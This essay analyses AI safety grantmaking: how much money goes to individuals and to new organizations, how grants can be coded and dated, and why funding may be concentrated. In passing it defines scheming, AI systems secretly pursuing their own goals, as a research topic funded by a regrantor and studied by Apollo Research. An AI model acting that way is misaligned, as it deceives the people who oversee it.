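The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF* lists friction around grants to individuals as one of several reasons for closing. The fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which bore the legal risk. Most grants fitted comfortably within what CEA could do, but many of those the post describes as most exciting went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy, and these took disproportionate time. The post calls leaving a matter of preference, since CEA's caution was reasonable, and adds that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Either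 reason could also help explain why the fund made so few grants in 2025, long before it closed.

Individuals can still apply to the LTFF's successor and to Lightcone Commons. BlueDot's career transition grants reached $5.65m within about six months of launch, roughly what the LTFF used to give all its recipients in a year. The LTFF's closure therefore hasn't obviously reduced the money available to individuals, although some of BlueDot's grants replace a Coefficient program rather than the LTFF.

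Manifund's regrantors can fund registered charities, individuals, and sometimes companies. They made 331 grants to 201 projects, so counting grants overstates the number of recipients by about two-thirds. For example, Forethought, which researches how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI, received five grants in February 2026.

In the cycle that began in April 2025, eight established or growing organizations got about $955,000 (48%) of the $2.0m: Forethought, Lyptus Research, Lightcone Infrastructure, Apart Research, AI Digest, Transluce, the Tarbell Center and PIBBSS. The 13 grants that were clearly for individuals came to about $117,000 (6%), including $38,000 for "General Career Support" and $502 for one person's travel to a conference. The titles of the remaining grants, which make up 46% of the money, don't show whether they went to individuals or organizations. "Synthesizing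 Standalone World-Models" ($40,000), for example, could be one researcher's project or a team's.

A program that relies on personal judgment can still end up funding organizations. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the regrantors, had wanted to fund individuals studying scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. He gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, and explained on Manifund that this wasn't the kind of grant he had planned.

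Manifund suggests making grants unsuited to publication through other funders, such as the LTFF, so its list probably lacks people who need privacy.

In this grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but only 33 received money. Funding all 91 at the same average grant size would have cost $2.8m instead of $1m, still less than 1% of what Coefficient's AI fund gave in 2025. The round's results count projects, so they don't directly show how many of the 33 were individuals.

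### When Coefficient handed its career grants to BlueDot

Coefficient Giving used to run a program for individuals. Its *Career development and transition funding* describes support for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and time to explore a new career, open to applicants in any country. In May 2026 BlueDot began evaluating applications with Coefficient, which still made the final decisions. On September 4 Coefficient handed the program to BlueDot, with a grant to support it.

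Coefficient's records now show a grant to one institution where they used to show grants to individuals. This change would appear in its records even if the same people kept getting the same amounts.

Suppose a funder divides $95m equally among 20 organizations and gives $5m to 100 people, $50,000 each. It then gives the $5m to a new institution, which takes over the grants to individuals.

| On the funder's own list | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
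|---|---|---|
| Grants | 120 | 21 |
| Individuals' share of the grants | 83% | 0% |
| Individuals' share of the money | 5% | 0% |
| Gini | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| HHI | 452 | 476 |

Individuals no longer appear on the list, yet the Gini coefficient falls to nearly zero, as if the money were now split almost equally. This happens because the 100 smallest recipients are now counted as one, which is about as large as each of the others. The HHI barely changes.

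The break in Coefficient's actual records may be smaller. Its two funds list only 232 grants for 2025, averaging $1.8m, so some of the program's recipients probably didn't have their own rows. Coefficient's list was already a poor source for counting the people it supported, and it is less useful for that after the transfer.

The transfer also changed who can get a grant. BlueDot Impact generally doesn't pay for master's degrees or PhDs with its career transition grants, and it expects people to work on their transition full-time. Of the four past recipients Coefficient profiles, only Bryce Cai, who planned to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety research, clearly fits these rules. Alexandra Souly used her grant for a master's degree in machine learning, Cecil Abungu used his second one for a PhD, and Robi Rahman studied AI part-time while finishing a master's. Those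 three would have had trouble getting at least one of their grants under the new rules, though a rapid grant of up to $20,000 might have covered some of Rahman's plan.

To measure support for individuals over time, an analyst should follow the program from Coefficient to BlueDot and treat September 2026 as a change of rules. After that date, the analyst should count individual grants from BlueDot's records and subtract the money Coefficient provided for them, to avoid counting it twice. This is hard because BlueDot's running totals are undated.

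### People paid through institutions

Outside programs like BlueDot's, grants for individuals often go to an institution first. SFF requires individuals to have a fiscal sponsor, so in its 2025 round James Payor's grant went to the Good Forever Foundation and David Lorell's went to Lightcone Infrastructure. A count based only on the column for the receiving charity would include no individuals.

Grants for professors' work can also be recorded under their university's name. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the University of Toronto as the recipient of a grant to study how sanctions could regulate groups of AI agents, but doesn't name the researcher. Some funders, such as the company Mercor, which announced a $5m AI safety fund in September 2026, pay awards only to the researcher's institution.

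Fellowships cause a different problem, because one grant to an institution can fund stipends for dozens of people. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists research programs, fellowships and residencies that take people from outside the usual hiring routes. Many of these programs pay a stipend or cover costs. A participant may have as much freedom as someone with a personal grant, but the funder's list shows only the organization running the program.

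Three organizations in SFF's 2025 round that support fellows, scholars or journalists (PIBBSS, MATS and the Tarbell Center) got a total of $2.09m. SFF gave them general support, so its list doesn't show how much they spent on stipends. If they spent half on stipends, about $1.04m went to individuals this way, more than the round's three named researchers received.

### A coding with three classes

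Salaries make up much of what organizations spend, so "money that ends up with a person" is too broad to be useful. It makes more sense to ask whether the funder chose a particular person and paid for that person's own plans. Two questions then divide the grants into three classes:

1. Is the grant mainly for one identifiable person's research, study, living costs or travel? If not, code it as **organization**. This class includes team projects and events, even if one organizer receives the money.
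2. If it is, who receives the payment? Code the grant as **person** if the individual does, and as **person through an institution** if a charity, university or company does.

Under these rules, BlueDot's career transition grants mostly count as grants to individuals, while its rapid grants need sorting one by one. A living stipend counts as a grant to an individual, and the budget for a local conference counts as a grant to an organization. A grant to a fellowship program also counts as a grant to an organization, because the program's staff choose the fellows. Any available figures for the fellows' stipends belong in a separate column, since adding them to the program's grant would count the same money twice.

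The classes are easy to apply to the 88 grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list because each entry includes a receiving charity and a purpose. No individual received money directly. Three grants each fund research led by one named person: $258,000 for John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for James Payor.

Three more recipients are borderline. The Eisenstat Research Program ($593,000) has one researcher's name but could employ several people. Angelina Wang's lab at Cornell ($170,000) has a named leader, and the Toronto NLP Group ($101,000) is a university team with no person's name in its title. The strict version below counts all three as organizations, and the broad version counts them as people paid through institutions.

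| Class | Grants, strict | Money, strict | Grants, broad | Money, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| Person through an institution | 3 (3.4%) | $0.69m (2.0%) | 6 (6.8%) | $1.55m (4.5%) |
| Organization | 85 (96.6%) | $33.64m (98.0%) | 82 (93.2%) | $32.78m (95.5%) |

The strict version is better for the two university groups, since a lab's money usually supports several people. The Eisenstat program could reasonably be classified as either an individual or an organization, and counting it alone as an individual would raise the share for individuals from 2.0% to 3.7%.

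Some organizations on the list may be one person working under a project name. SFF's list doesn't include staff numbers, but two possible cases are AI Lab Watch ($371,000) and Missing Measures ($338,000), both funded through Lightcone Infrastructure. Counting these two as individuals in the broad version would bring individuals' share of the money to 6.6%. An analyst could check such cases on the projects' websites, but individuals' share would still be far below half.

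Few of the grants went to individuals, but those that did weren't especially small. Grants to the three named researchers averaged $230,000, close to the round's median of about $240,000 and almost four times BlueDot's average career transition grant. The gap with BlueDot doesn't show that SFF pays people better, because SFF's grants carry no stated period and may pay for assistants. Grant size also can't be used to tell individuals from organizations. A rule that treated every grant under $100,000 as going to an individual would miss all three researchers and would count organizations such as the Millennium Project and ALLFED as individuals.

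### Coding the whole field

*Announcing Trace* describes breakdowns by funder, organization and cause area, but not by whether a recipient is an individual. To get that breakdown, someone would have to sort more than 1,800 recipients into the three classes. How many they need to sort depends on whether they want individuals' share of the money or their share of the grants.

For the money, only the largest grants need careful reading, as when sorting technical grants from other work.

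When the share is measured by number of grants, each small grant counts as much as Resolution's $160m, but a random sample would be enough to estimate it. Classifying 100 randomly chosen rapid grants from BlueDot's searchable list would give the share that went to individuals to within about nine percentage points, at the 95% confidence level. This estimate would apply only to the listed grants. The unlisted ones are larger on average and could include a different mix of people and projects.

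## How much goes to new organizations rather than established ones?

Grant databases such as those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy list the date of each grant but not when the recipient was founded. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of AI safety grants by the recipient's age, so an analyst who wants one has to find out when each recipient started.

Three dates can stand in for the missing one:

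- **Year of incorporation**, when the organization became a legal entity of its own. Registries and tax filings usually show it, but a project under a fiscal sponsor doesn't have one.
- **Year work began.** This is closest to what most people mean by a new organization. Finding it takes some reading of websites and launch posts, and the answer is sometimes vague because people drift into a project before they name it.
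- **Year of the first public grant.** An analyst can get this from the databases alone, but it depends on which databases they have and what name the funder used.

### METR, Timaeus and Resolution

The AI testing organization METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and later announced under that name that it would become a standalone nonprofit. GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, a charity profile based partly on tax filings, gives 2024 as the founding year. But SFF recommended $3,247,000 for "Alignment Research Center (Evals Team)" in the first half of 2023. A search of SFF's table for METR's current name returns a first grant of $204,000 in 2024 and misses the 2023 recommendation, which was about 16 times as large.

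Suppose an organization counts as new if it started less than three years before the grant, subtracting one calendar year from the other. When SFF recommended $2.2m for METR in 2026, METR was new if we date it from its incorporation in 2024, but established if we date it from when its work began or from its first public grant, both in 2023 or earlier.

Timaeus started as a planned six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Its first funding came in August 2023 from four Manifund regrantors, who gave a total of $143,200, according to Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?*. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023) listed $112,000 of this under the name of one founder, Jesse Hoogland, so a search for "Timaeus" would miss it. The group announced its launch that October and got $455,000 from SFF later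 in the fall. SFF's table lists Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor, as the receiving charity in 2023 and 2024, and Timaeus's own legal entity only from 2025.

Resolution then absorbed Timaeus. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) describes Resolution as established in June 2026, and Coefficient Giving calls it a new organization. But its staff had worked together before. Four of the seven founders named in its launch post came from Timaeus, and the other three came from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute. If Resolution's age is counted from Timaeus's start, it was 35 months old when it announced its grant in July 2026. That is just under three years, although subtracting the calendar years gives exactly three.

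Coefficient's AI grants for 2026 come to $481m, including the three large grants missing from its list. Resolution accounts for $160m of this and the institute that Jacob Tsimerman is setting up accounts for $10m, so at least 35% went to new organizations. The share could be higher, because some of the 75 listed grants may also have gone to new organizations. If Resolution counts as a continuation of Timaeus, the minimum drops to 2%.

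The grant can also be split between new and older organizations. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates that roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but conservatively credits Timaeus with only 20% of the $160m. Counting 20% of the grant as money for an older organization makes the minimum 29%, and counting half makes it 19%.

Manifund uses the 20% to calculate a return on its early grant, as if Timaeus had been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and 20% of Resolution's grant is $32m, about 53 times as much. The example shows how small early funding can be compared with later funding. It is weak evidence about new organizations in general, because Manifund chose it in hindsight from more than 300 regrants and because the calculation measures success by how much a later funder gave.

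### The twenty largest grants of one round

The 20 largest grants in SFF's 2025 round total $20.05m, or 58% of the round's money. Fourteen of the 20 recipients first appear in SFF's table in 2023 or later. Measured from their first public grant, they are under three years old, unless another funder's records show an earlier grant.

We can estimate a recipient's year of incorporation from the first time SFF's table names its own legal entity as the receiving charity. Lightcone Infrastructure and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) then count as new, because other charities used to receive their money. Recipients that still use a sponsor keep the date of their first listing. This method puts the share going to new organizations at 80%, which is too high because an entity may have existed for decades before SFF funded it. At least three recipients were already well established. RAND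 dates from the 1940s, while Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Foundation for American Innovation, formerly the Lincoln Network, date from the 2010s. The last two rows of the table exclude these three.

| Starting date used | Recipients under three years old | Money they got | Share of the $20.05m |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grant in SFF's table | 14 of 20 | $14.0m | 70% |
| Year of incorporation | at most 13 | at most $13.6m | at most 68% |
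| Year work began | at most 11 | at most $11.5m | at most 57% |

The share in the last row is probably still well above the true figure. SecureDNA, PIBBSS, the Tarbell Center and SecureBio count as new because SFF first listed them in 2023 or 2024, but they had probably all begun work by 2022. Without them the share is 37%. But SFF's money for RAND was for its Technology and Security Policy Center, which is much younger than RAND. Counting the center as a new organization would add five percentage points.

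Depending on how age is defined, either 70% or little more than a third of the money from the same 20 grants went to young organizations. The age cutoff matters as much as the definition: counting from an organization's first SFF grant, 70% of the money went to recipients under three years old, 40% to those under two, and 15% to those appearing for the first time. The whole drop from 70% to 40% comes from six recipients that SFF first listed in a single round in the second half of 2023.

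### First-time recipients

SFF's table goes back to 2019, so we can count how much of each recent round went to recipients that had not appeared in it before. We matched obvious name changes, such as Encode Justice and Encode AI Corporation, by hand.

| Round | First-time grants | Money | Share of the round | Average, first-time | Average, returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 of 88 | $10.5m | 31% | $240,000 | $541,000 |
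| 2026 Main Round | 49 of 115 | $21.7m | 34% | $443,000 | $628,000 |

Half of the grants in 2025 went to first-time recipients, but returning recipients got more than twice as much each. The gap narrowed in 2026, mostly because of grants to Oath Technologies ($2.98m) and Atlas Computing ($2.78m). Together, they received over a quarter of the money that went to first-time recipients.

Those two may not be newcomers, because both received their money through Convergent Research, which had its own SFF grant in 2022. If we count Convergent Research as the recipient, the first-time share for 2026 falls from 34% to 25%. Three recipients that we counted as returning could also be new. Less Death was the receiving charity for the Vitalism Charity Project in 2025, and the other two are university labs whose institutions had received money for similar work. Counting all three as new raises the share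 to 37%.

First-time recipients also include established organizations. RAND, Metaculus and the Center for Humane Technology, which has existed since 2018, received $2.24m, about a fifth of the first-time money in 2025. A new organization's second grant doesn't count as first-time money, even if the organization is only a few months old.

Some recipients had earlier grants that are missing from the main table. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published a longer list for the second half of 2023 that included money from Lightspeed Grants. It lists $30,000 for "Bos Catalyze Impact" and $266,000 for "Payor Alignment Research". Without those grants, the main table makes Catalyze Impact and James Payor look like first-time recipients in 2025, when Payor received less than he had in 2023. Correcting these two lowers the first-time recipients' share for 2025 only from 31% to 30%, but a search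 through every other funder's records would surely find more such cases.

### Biases in the dates

Any measure based on first grants exaggerates newness in a database's early years. SFF's first listed round, in the third quarter of 2019, went entirely to "first-time" recipients, including the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute, both of which were already several years old. The first-time share was 71% in the next round and later fell to about a third. Some of that decline must be due to the table containing more earlier grants to check against. An analyst can reduce the problem by ignoring the first few years, but adding an older source to a merged database like Trace can still reveal earlier grants to organizations that had been counted as last year's newcomers.

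Another problem is that founding dates are much harder to find for organizations that have closed and no longer have a website or staff who can answer an email. SFF recommended money for 17 recipients in the second half of 2021, and nine of them appear again in 2025 or 2026. One of the nine, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is listed as Alpenglow Group Limited in the 2021 records, so matching by name alone would find only eight. Not all of the recipients that don't reappear have closed. By late 2026 the LTFF had shut down, but the EA Infrastructure Fund was still hiring.

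Estimates for past years may understate the share of money that went to young organizations, because young organizations probably close more often and a closed organization's founding date can be hard to find. Suppose a funder gave $10m to young organizations and $10m to old ones some years ago, and organizations that have since closed received $5m of the young group's money and $1m of the old group's. If nobody can find the closed organizations' founding dates, an analyst can count only $5m for young organizations and $9m for old ones. The young share then appears to be 36% instead of 50%.

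New organizations that grow fast also look older than they are. Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI systems, launched in May 2023 with eight people and now has around forty, Manifund (2026) reports. It had raised $2m from Open Philanthropy and SFF before Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000 later that year. Under a two-year cutoff, any grant it received after May 2025 counts as money for an established organization.

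Timaeus shows how much the counting method can change the total going to new organizations. In 2025 Coefficient gave it two grants worth $3.5m, almost six times what it had raised in 2023. A count of first-time recipients across all funders would include only the $143,200 from Manifund's regrantors. If each funder were counted separately, Timaeus would be a first-time recipient once for each funder. Neither method works very well for a group that was about two years old and still growing when it received the large grants.

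Sometimes an organization's first grant comes before its founding. In October 2023 a Manifund regrantor gave $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2m. An analyst could date Eleos from Long's grant or from its founding, but should apply the same rule to Hoogland's grant and Timaeus.

Reporting shares for several age bands, such as under one year, one to three, three to five and over five, is therefore better than reporting a single share for "new" organizations. The data should have a separate column for each of the three dates, left blank where a recipient's date is unknown.

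### Programs for founders

Some funders now have programs for people who want to start organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, is a call for founders to take on problems that nobody is currently responsible for. Manifund's funder bulletin lists award sizes for this and similar programs.

| Program | What it funds | Size of an award | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
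| Project Tailwind | New AI safety organizations | $200,000 to $2m (pre-seed), $2m to $20m (seed), $20m to over $200m (scale) | – |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | New projects and organizations in AI safety or biosecurity | $20,000 to $200,000 over 6 to 12 months | No published count or total |
| BlueDot Incubator Week | Founders who attend a five-day program | Up to $200,000 | 50 participants, who raised over $10m from others |
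| Halcyon Futures | New organizations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity | Up to $3m for nonprofits; investments in companies up to $5m or more | 30 organizations and companies launched, with $500m in later funding |

These figures are possible award sizes, not amounts spent, so they don't show what share of the field's money goes to new organizations. Halcyon's $500m is the largest reported result, but it includes companies and work outside AI safety, and much of it may be investment rather than grants. It averages about $17m per launch, though a few very successful companies could account for most of it.

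BlueDot's largest seed grant is the same size as Tailwind's smallest award, and BlueDot offers to introduce its grantees to later funders, including Coefficient and Longview. A founder could therefore start with $50,000 and move to much larger grants without first spending years building a reputation. So far, though, all ten projects that BlueDot suggests for seed grants are in biosecurity, with AI safety ideas still to come.

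Tailwind will probably have the largest effect on the totals. A single $20m award, the bottom of its highest range, would equal 100 of BlueDot's largest seed grants. Funding for new organizations could therefore grow quickly while becoming very concentrated among a few of them.

Other funds are open to new organizations but not reserved for them. The GTR AI Safety Fund supports both individuals and early-stage organizations with €50m over three to seven years (about €7m to €17m a year). The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is similarly broad. An analyst would again have to look up when each grantee was founded to learn how much of either fund's money reaches new organizations.

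## Do these figures show that funders favour large, established organizations?

No. The records show that most AI safety money goes out in large grants, but not why. Funders may prefer organizations they know, or lack the time to look at small ones. But good groups also grow, some work is expensive, and small projects may get their money elsewhere. Any of these could produce a similar list of grants.

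### The cost of evaluating a grant

Suppose a grantmaker needs 40 hours to evaluate a proposal of any size, and each hour costs the funder $150. Each evaluation then costs $6,000, which is 24% of a $25,000 grant and 0.4% of a $1.6m grant. The funder would need 160,000 hours of work, or about 90 grantmakers working full-time for a year, to give away $100m in $25,000 grants. It would need 2,500 hours, less than two people's work for a year, to give away the same amount in $1.6m grants.

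At these prices, a $25,000 grant has to do only about 24% more good per dollar than a $1.6m one to make up for the extra evaluation cost, if the funder approves everything it evaluates. Rejections make this handicap much bigger. If the funder approves one proposal in ten, it spends $60,000 on evaluation for every grant it makes, and the $25,000 grant has to do about 3.3 times as much good per dollar.

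The argument is even stronger if the funder can't hire enough people at any reasonable salary. Coefficient's job advertisement said that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30m in the first year, which is almost $17,000 per working hour. Spending 40 hours on a $25,000 grant would then delay about $670,000 in other grants. The loss is smaller than that, because the funder keeps the money and can grant it later. But the delay explains how a funder could neglect small grants even if it can easily afford $6,000 per evaluation.

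Evaluation costs could also lead funders to favour organizations they already know. If a renewal takes 10 hours instead of 40, the funder saves $4,500, which is 18% of a $25,000 grant but only 0.3% of a $1.6m grant. So if this were the main reason for funding familiar groups, newcomers should be rarest among small grants. SFF's 2025 round had the opposite pattern, with first-time recipients getting less than half as much on average as returning ones. That is only weak evidence against the explanation, since new organizations also tend to ask for less.

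### What grantmakers report

Peter Favaloro, who works on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed in a forum comment that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this work for a year or two, partly because it was hard to hire people with enough technical knowledge. When Open Philanthropy called for expressions of interest, it warned that it might pause the call if it lacked the staff to evaluate them. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) admits that the funder was slow to act on its view that technical safety work had become more valuable. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says much of the field's new money could take years to distribute because there are too few grantmakers, though Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and supplied interviews for the article.

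These statements are good evidence that staff were scarce, but not that small or new groups suffered more than large ones. Benjamin Todd makes that connection in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. He had just evaluated applications for SFF, and he thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss individuals, urgent requests and new organizations that needed less than $250,000. He suggested that smaller donors act as "angel donors" who find promising groups and pass them on to Open Philanthropy to scale up. His account is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how many good groups Open Philanthropy had missed.

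In the comment, Favaloro also responds to the argument, writing that when Open Philanthropy looked for technical grants it was missing, it was somewhat surprised to find few that were both excellent and ready to fund. Manifund also reports a lack of good opportunities in the field, and gives this as a reason to make small early grants that create new ones.

Favaloro's remark is decent evidence that Open Philanthropy was not ignoring a large stock of excellent proposals, but it concerned only "ready" ones, so it is little help in estimating how many projects small grants could start. A search for finished proposals will miss someone who needs $30,000 to find out whether an idea works. For example, Rob Long, the AI consciousness researcher, was unsure whether to ask even for a desk and access to AI models, and a Manifund regrantor solved the problem by paying for five weeks of his time.

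Some small projects also need more checking than their budgets suggest. In the comments on *some things i noticed while larping as a grantmaker*, a 2026 post about making grants, one participant thinks their area of work probably has far fewer small one-off opportunities than another, and that more of them carry a substantial risk of harm. A grantmaker can't safely approve a $20,000 project after half an hour's reading if it could do serious damage.

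Where the risks are low, funders can spend less time on evaluation. BlueDot's rapid grants average $3,000, so 40 hours of evaluation would cost twice as much as the grant, and BlueDot must be spending far less time than that. Lightcone Commons lets several funders rely on the same evaluators and split the cost of a grant. If four funders would otherwise each have evaluated the same $25,000 project, sharing the work saves $18,000. The remaining $6,000 is still 24% of the grant, so small grants still cost more to evaluate than large ones as a share of the grant.

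### Growth can produce the same distribution

Suppose a funder gives $100,000 each to 81 new groups every year. A third of them do well, and the funder triples their grants the following year. The others get nothing more. The funder applies the same rule after each grant, and groups leave the program after their fifth. Once the program has run for five years, a single year's list looks like this:

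| Grant | Recipients | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81 | $100,000 | $8.1m |
| Second | 27 | $300,000 | $8.1m |
| Third | 9 | $900,000 | $8.1m |
| Fourth | 3 | $2.7m | $8.1m |
| Fifth | 1 | $8.1m | $8.1m |

The funder does not consider size or age when it decides on renewals. A group with $100,000 has the same one-in-three chance of renewal as a group with $2.7m. The money is still concentrated, which a critic could easily read as favouritism. The ten largest recipients get 53% of it, and groups that the funder had supported before get 80%. The Gini coefficient is 0.61 and the HHI is 598, the same as if about 17 recipients received equal shares.

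If 500 equally good new groups applied every year and the funder ignored 419 of them because it had no time to read their proposals, the list would be the same.

Timaeus and Apollo Research both started small and grew, so this process does happen in AI safety, but that doesn't show that funders reward the right groups. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) discusses the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the tendency of recognition to go to people who already have it. Funders judge researchers partly by their past achievements, and earlier funding helps produce those achievements. If the funder in the example had picked its successful third at random, its list would look the same, and the surviving groups would still have the longest records of accomplishment.

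### Expensive work, other donors and delegation

Some work can't be done on a small grant. For example, Todd noted that METR's budget for computing power was growing very rapidly. Salaries alone can also explain many of the large grants. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, a study of Danish centers of excellence, summarizes earlier research suggesting that groups need about five to eight members to work well, and reports no conclusive evidence that larger groups benefit from their size. At an assumed $150,000 per person per year, six people cost $2.7m over three years. A grant that looks large in a database may therefore support a team close to the smallest size that works well.

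The amount an organization raises from other donors can limit how much it will accept from one funder. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Suppose two groups both refuse to take more than half of their budgets from Good Ventures. If one has raised $100,000 elsewhere and the other $5m, the first can accept at most $100,000 and the second $5m, even if the funder thinks equally well of both. This limit makes organizations less dependent on one donor, but it lets groups that are already good at raising money receive larger grants.

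Sometimes the topic matters more than the age or size of the organization. According to Todd, Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and organizations in the rationality community, such as MIRI, Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality. These three lost funding even though they were among the older organizations in the field. Todd guessed that groups working in areas Good Ventures didn't fund, or only partly funded, had access to only about 25% of the available philanthropic money. He also estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good to get money in SFF's round. Lightcone's exclusion wasn't permanent, since Moskovitz became its largest funder in SFF's 2026 round.

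Funders can also set grant sizes before anyone applies. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals run with Macroscopic, offers about $10m and expects most grants to be between $100,000 and $2m. A list of the winners won't show whether there were good projects that needed $30,000, because few people with such projects will apply. When grantmaking.ai invited small requests, it received 581 applications.

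Finally, a large funder may leave small grants to someone else, as Coefficient did when it handed its career grants to BlueDot. This can explain why Coefficient's own list contains few small grants, but not why small grants make up so little of the money in the whole field, because a complete merged list would include BlueDot's grants. Their share is low mostly because each grant is so small. A thousand grants of $25,000 would total $25m, about 4% of the $566m counted for 2025.

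### Missing denominators

A grant list includes only successful applications. Suppose it shows 30 grants to established organizations and 10 to new ones. If 60 established and 20 new organizations applied, the funder funded half of each group. If 40 established and 200 new organizations applied, it funded 75% of the established ones and 5% of the new ones.

Even the second case wouldn't prove the funder was unfair, because most of the 200 proposals might have been weak. An analyst would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the funder's decision. Acceptance rates also leave out people who never apply, including those who give up after an informal conversation with a grantmaker.

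The amount requested matters too, because a $200,000 grant could be everything a small team asked for or a fifth of what it needed. A funder may also reject an excellent group because another donor has already paid for its plans. Grant lists rarely include a group's other income, so an analyst can't tell whether the funder rejected it for this reason or because it thought the work was poor.

The lists also don't record what grantees achieved. If a funder doubles an organization's grant, the database entry would be the same whether the organization did excellent work, its costs rose, or the funder found it unpleasant to turn down a long-standing grantee.

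### Is concentration wasteful?

Concentration wastes money only if moving some of it from large recipients to smaller ones would achieve more. Nobody has measured this for AI safety, but researchers have long debated it for science funding. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 papers closely for their review, *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2020).

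Two Canadian studies measure how a researcher's output changes with funding. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, write the relationship as

impact = a × (funding)ᵇ

The exponent b describes how impact changes with grant size. If b is 1, doubling the money is associated with doubling the impact. If b is less than 1, returns diminish, and splitting a grant equally between two equally able researchers multiplies the total impact by 2¹⁻ᵇ. At b = 0.25, doubling one researcher's grant increases their impact by 19%, while splitting the original grant between two researchers increases the total impact by 68%.

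Fortin and Currie compared 374 university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution, using four measures based on publications and citations. Of the 12 exponents they estimated for the full groups, seven were significantly below 1, meaning that the measure rose less than proportionally with funding. The other five were statistically compatible with proportional returns. Two researchers with average grants together produced 20% more highly cited articles than one researcher with twice the average grant. But funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers, so grant size was a poor guide to what a researcher would produce.

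Mongeon and colleagues studied 12,720 researchers in Québec. Between 1998 and 2012, about a fifth of those in health and social science received 80% of the money in their fields. The researchers estimated the same kind of exponent twice, with and without outliers, such as people with large grants and little output.

| Field | Articles, everyone | Articles, without outliers | Most-cited articles, everyone | Most-cited articles, without outliers |
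|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Returns diminish in every case except one. In natural sciences and engineering, removing 60 of the 3,142 researchers raises the exponent for the most-cited articles from 0.24 to 1.22, which would favour large grants. The general finding of diminishing returns looks solid, but the exponents are sensitive to small changes in the sample.

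Diminishing returns also don't imply that everyone should get the same amount. Suppose that b is the same for all groups but that some have a higher a, so they achieve more at every level of funding. Total impact is highest when the last dollar does equal good everywhere, which happens when

funding of each group ∝ a^(1/(1 − b))

If b is 0.5, a group that is twice as productive as another should get four times as much money. At b = 0.75 it should get 16 times as much, and at b = 0.9 about a thousand times as much. So a very concentrated distribution of grants could be the best one even though every recipient has diminishing returns.

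This assumes that the funder knows which groups are better. Fortin and Currie's results are mixed. Researchers who had high impact in one four-year period tended to have high impact in the next, so track records help predict impact. But researchers whose grants grew didn't predictably produce more afterwards. Fortin and Currie suggest treating each grantee as an experiment, since funding more people gives more chances of an important result.

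*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives the case for concentrating money: a few scientists produce far more than the rest, small groups may lack the critical mass for big advances, and expensive facilities such as telescopes and supercomputers can serve many researchers. The last argument fits AI safety well only if a large organization shares its tools or computing power with others.

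### How far this carries over to AI safety

The Canadian results are a reason to doubt that large grants automatically achieve more per dollar, but Coefficient can't use them to determine how large its grants should be.

The researchers in Fortin and Currie's study already had university jobs, and their grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork. A grant to a new AI safety group may have to cover all its costs, including the director's salary and the rent. Two professors who split a research grant can therefore both keep working, but two groups that split the budget of a four-person start-up may both be unable to do the work.

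Overheads also complicate the comparison. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, an article about American medical research, puts total costs at about $1.50 for each dollar of direct research costs. Comparing a professor's direct costs with an independent organization's whole budget would therefore make the organization look more expensive than it is.

The grants also differ in size. Those Fortin and Currie studied were all far below $700,000 a year, the level at which an earlier American study found that productivity stopped rising. Coefficient's largest AI safety grants fund whole organizations at tens of millions of dollars a year, a range the Canadian data doesn't cover.

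Citations are a poor measure of much AI safety work. A policy institute may do its most useful work in private meetings, and a training program mainly produces trained people. An evaluation that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model could be worth more than a hundred papers. The wide variation among people with similar grants probably does carry over to AI safety, which makes it risky to assume that a few recipients include all the best ones.

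### Data that could separate the explanations

Funders already have most of the information needed to test these explanations. The table shows what to expect under each explanation if a funder hires more grantmakers but keeps the same budget.

| Explanation | What application records should show | Effect of more grantmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation takes too much time | Small requests are rejected or left waiting more often than equally good large ones | More small grants |
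| Good groups grow | Equally good new and old groups have similar chances | Little change |
| The work is expensive | Large grants match large, necessary budgets | Little change |
| Few small groups apply | Small requests are rare but succeed at normal rates | Little change, unless staff go looking for projects |
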